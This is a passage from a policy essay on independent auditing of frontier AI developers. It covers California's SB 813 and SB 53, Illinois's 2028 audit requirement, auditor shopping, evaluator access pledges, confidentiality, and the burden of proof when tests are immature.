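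The audit report goes to the developer. Approved auditors must also report to the state each year, but those reports cover their methods, management and funding rather than their findings at each company. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists what an audit report must contain, including results, limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report for at least ten years, so investigators might later find an unfavourable one.

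The possibility that audit results will be used in court may discourage voluntary audits. Under SB 813, a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. A developer confident in its model therefore has a reason to commission an audit, but one with doubts may prefer not to, because plaintiffs could obtain a bad result. Customers and insurers could counter this by treating the absence of an audit as a bad sign. But as long as there are few qualified auditors, a developer without an audit can plausibly say that it couldn't get one.

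An earlier draft of SB 813 offered developers a larger reward for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have attracted more developers, but it would also have raised R, the value of approval, so audits would have had to be stricter to keep unfit models out. The weaker rule in the final law is safer while auditors are inexperienced.

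Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers will no longer be able to avoid bad news by skipping them. The requirement alone doesn't make the auditor independent. If a developer can approach several auditors and hire whichever seems most lenient, it can comply with the law and still learn little. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this danger to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for a favourable rating.

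In November 2026, the experts advising California recommended that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California, their proposals would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. This would address two weaknesses of the present system, which lets developers decline evaluation and write the standards they must meet. Any bill would still have to settle who assigns the evaluator, who pays and whether the state receives unfavourable results directly. A bill in Congress called the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law.

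Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who is present while the developer runs its tests can see which ones it omits from its report. This is the main advantage over an auditor who receives a finished file. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that chooses whom to admit can also decide not to renew the arrangement. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Governor Newsom's September order asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to admit a state-designated organisation, which the developers would find harder to dismiss.

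Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But if the developer chose the evaluator, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, as with the auditors in Gujarat. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff and leave them full control over what they write. Each group would then know that another might find what it missed. This works only if all the groups can publish. Otherwise, the developer could again select its evidence by choosing among their reports.

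### Developers' objections

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opposition. Cost is a common objection. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 quotes a warning that having to coordinate responsibilities could make the law more expensive to carry out. The direct cost is small for the largest developers, since a $10 million audit is 0.1% of the value of a $10 billion model. Delay may cost far more, and a fixed price is a greater burden for small companies. SB 813 is meant to limit duplication by requiring the state to accept, as far as practicable, audits that developers have already obtained under similar requirements. A state could also require deeper audits only of the most capable models.

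The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees the evidence than to refuse an audit. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a browser could help criminals, and training records contain trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could get a summary, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators could get the full report. The public would have to trust the auditor, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

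Few people are qualified for this work, and they move between AI developers and the organizations that oversee them. Of the contributors to Ziosi and others' Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, one now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. Long waiting periods would make auditors more independent but could make them harder to recruit.

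The hardest objection to answer is that tests are too immature for the law to rely on. A legal standard could lock in a poor test and leave developers little reason to look for a better one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan sees the opposite risk, that without strong legal requirements companies will test mainly to reassure the public. They can both be right, because a developer that wants to reassure the public will choose an easy test whether or not the law requires testing. SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria regularly, which helps only if the revisions keep up with changes in the models.

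Immature tests don't settle who should bear the burden of proof. If the law requires safeguards only after a model is proven dangerous, weak tests benefit the developer, which then has little reason to improve them. If it requires safeguards until a model is proven safe, weak tests keep them in place, including on some models that don't need them. Those false alarms may be acceptable for a model that could plausibly cause a disaster. For a much less capable model, where the danger is remote before any testing, the state would impose large burdens to catch few dangerous models.
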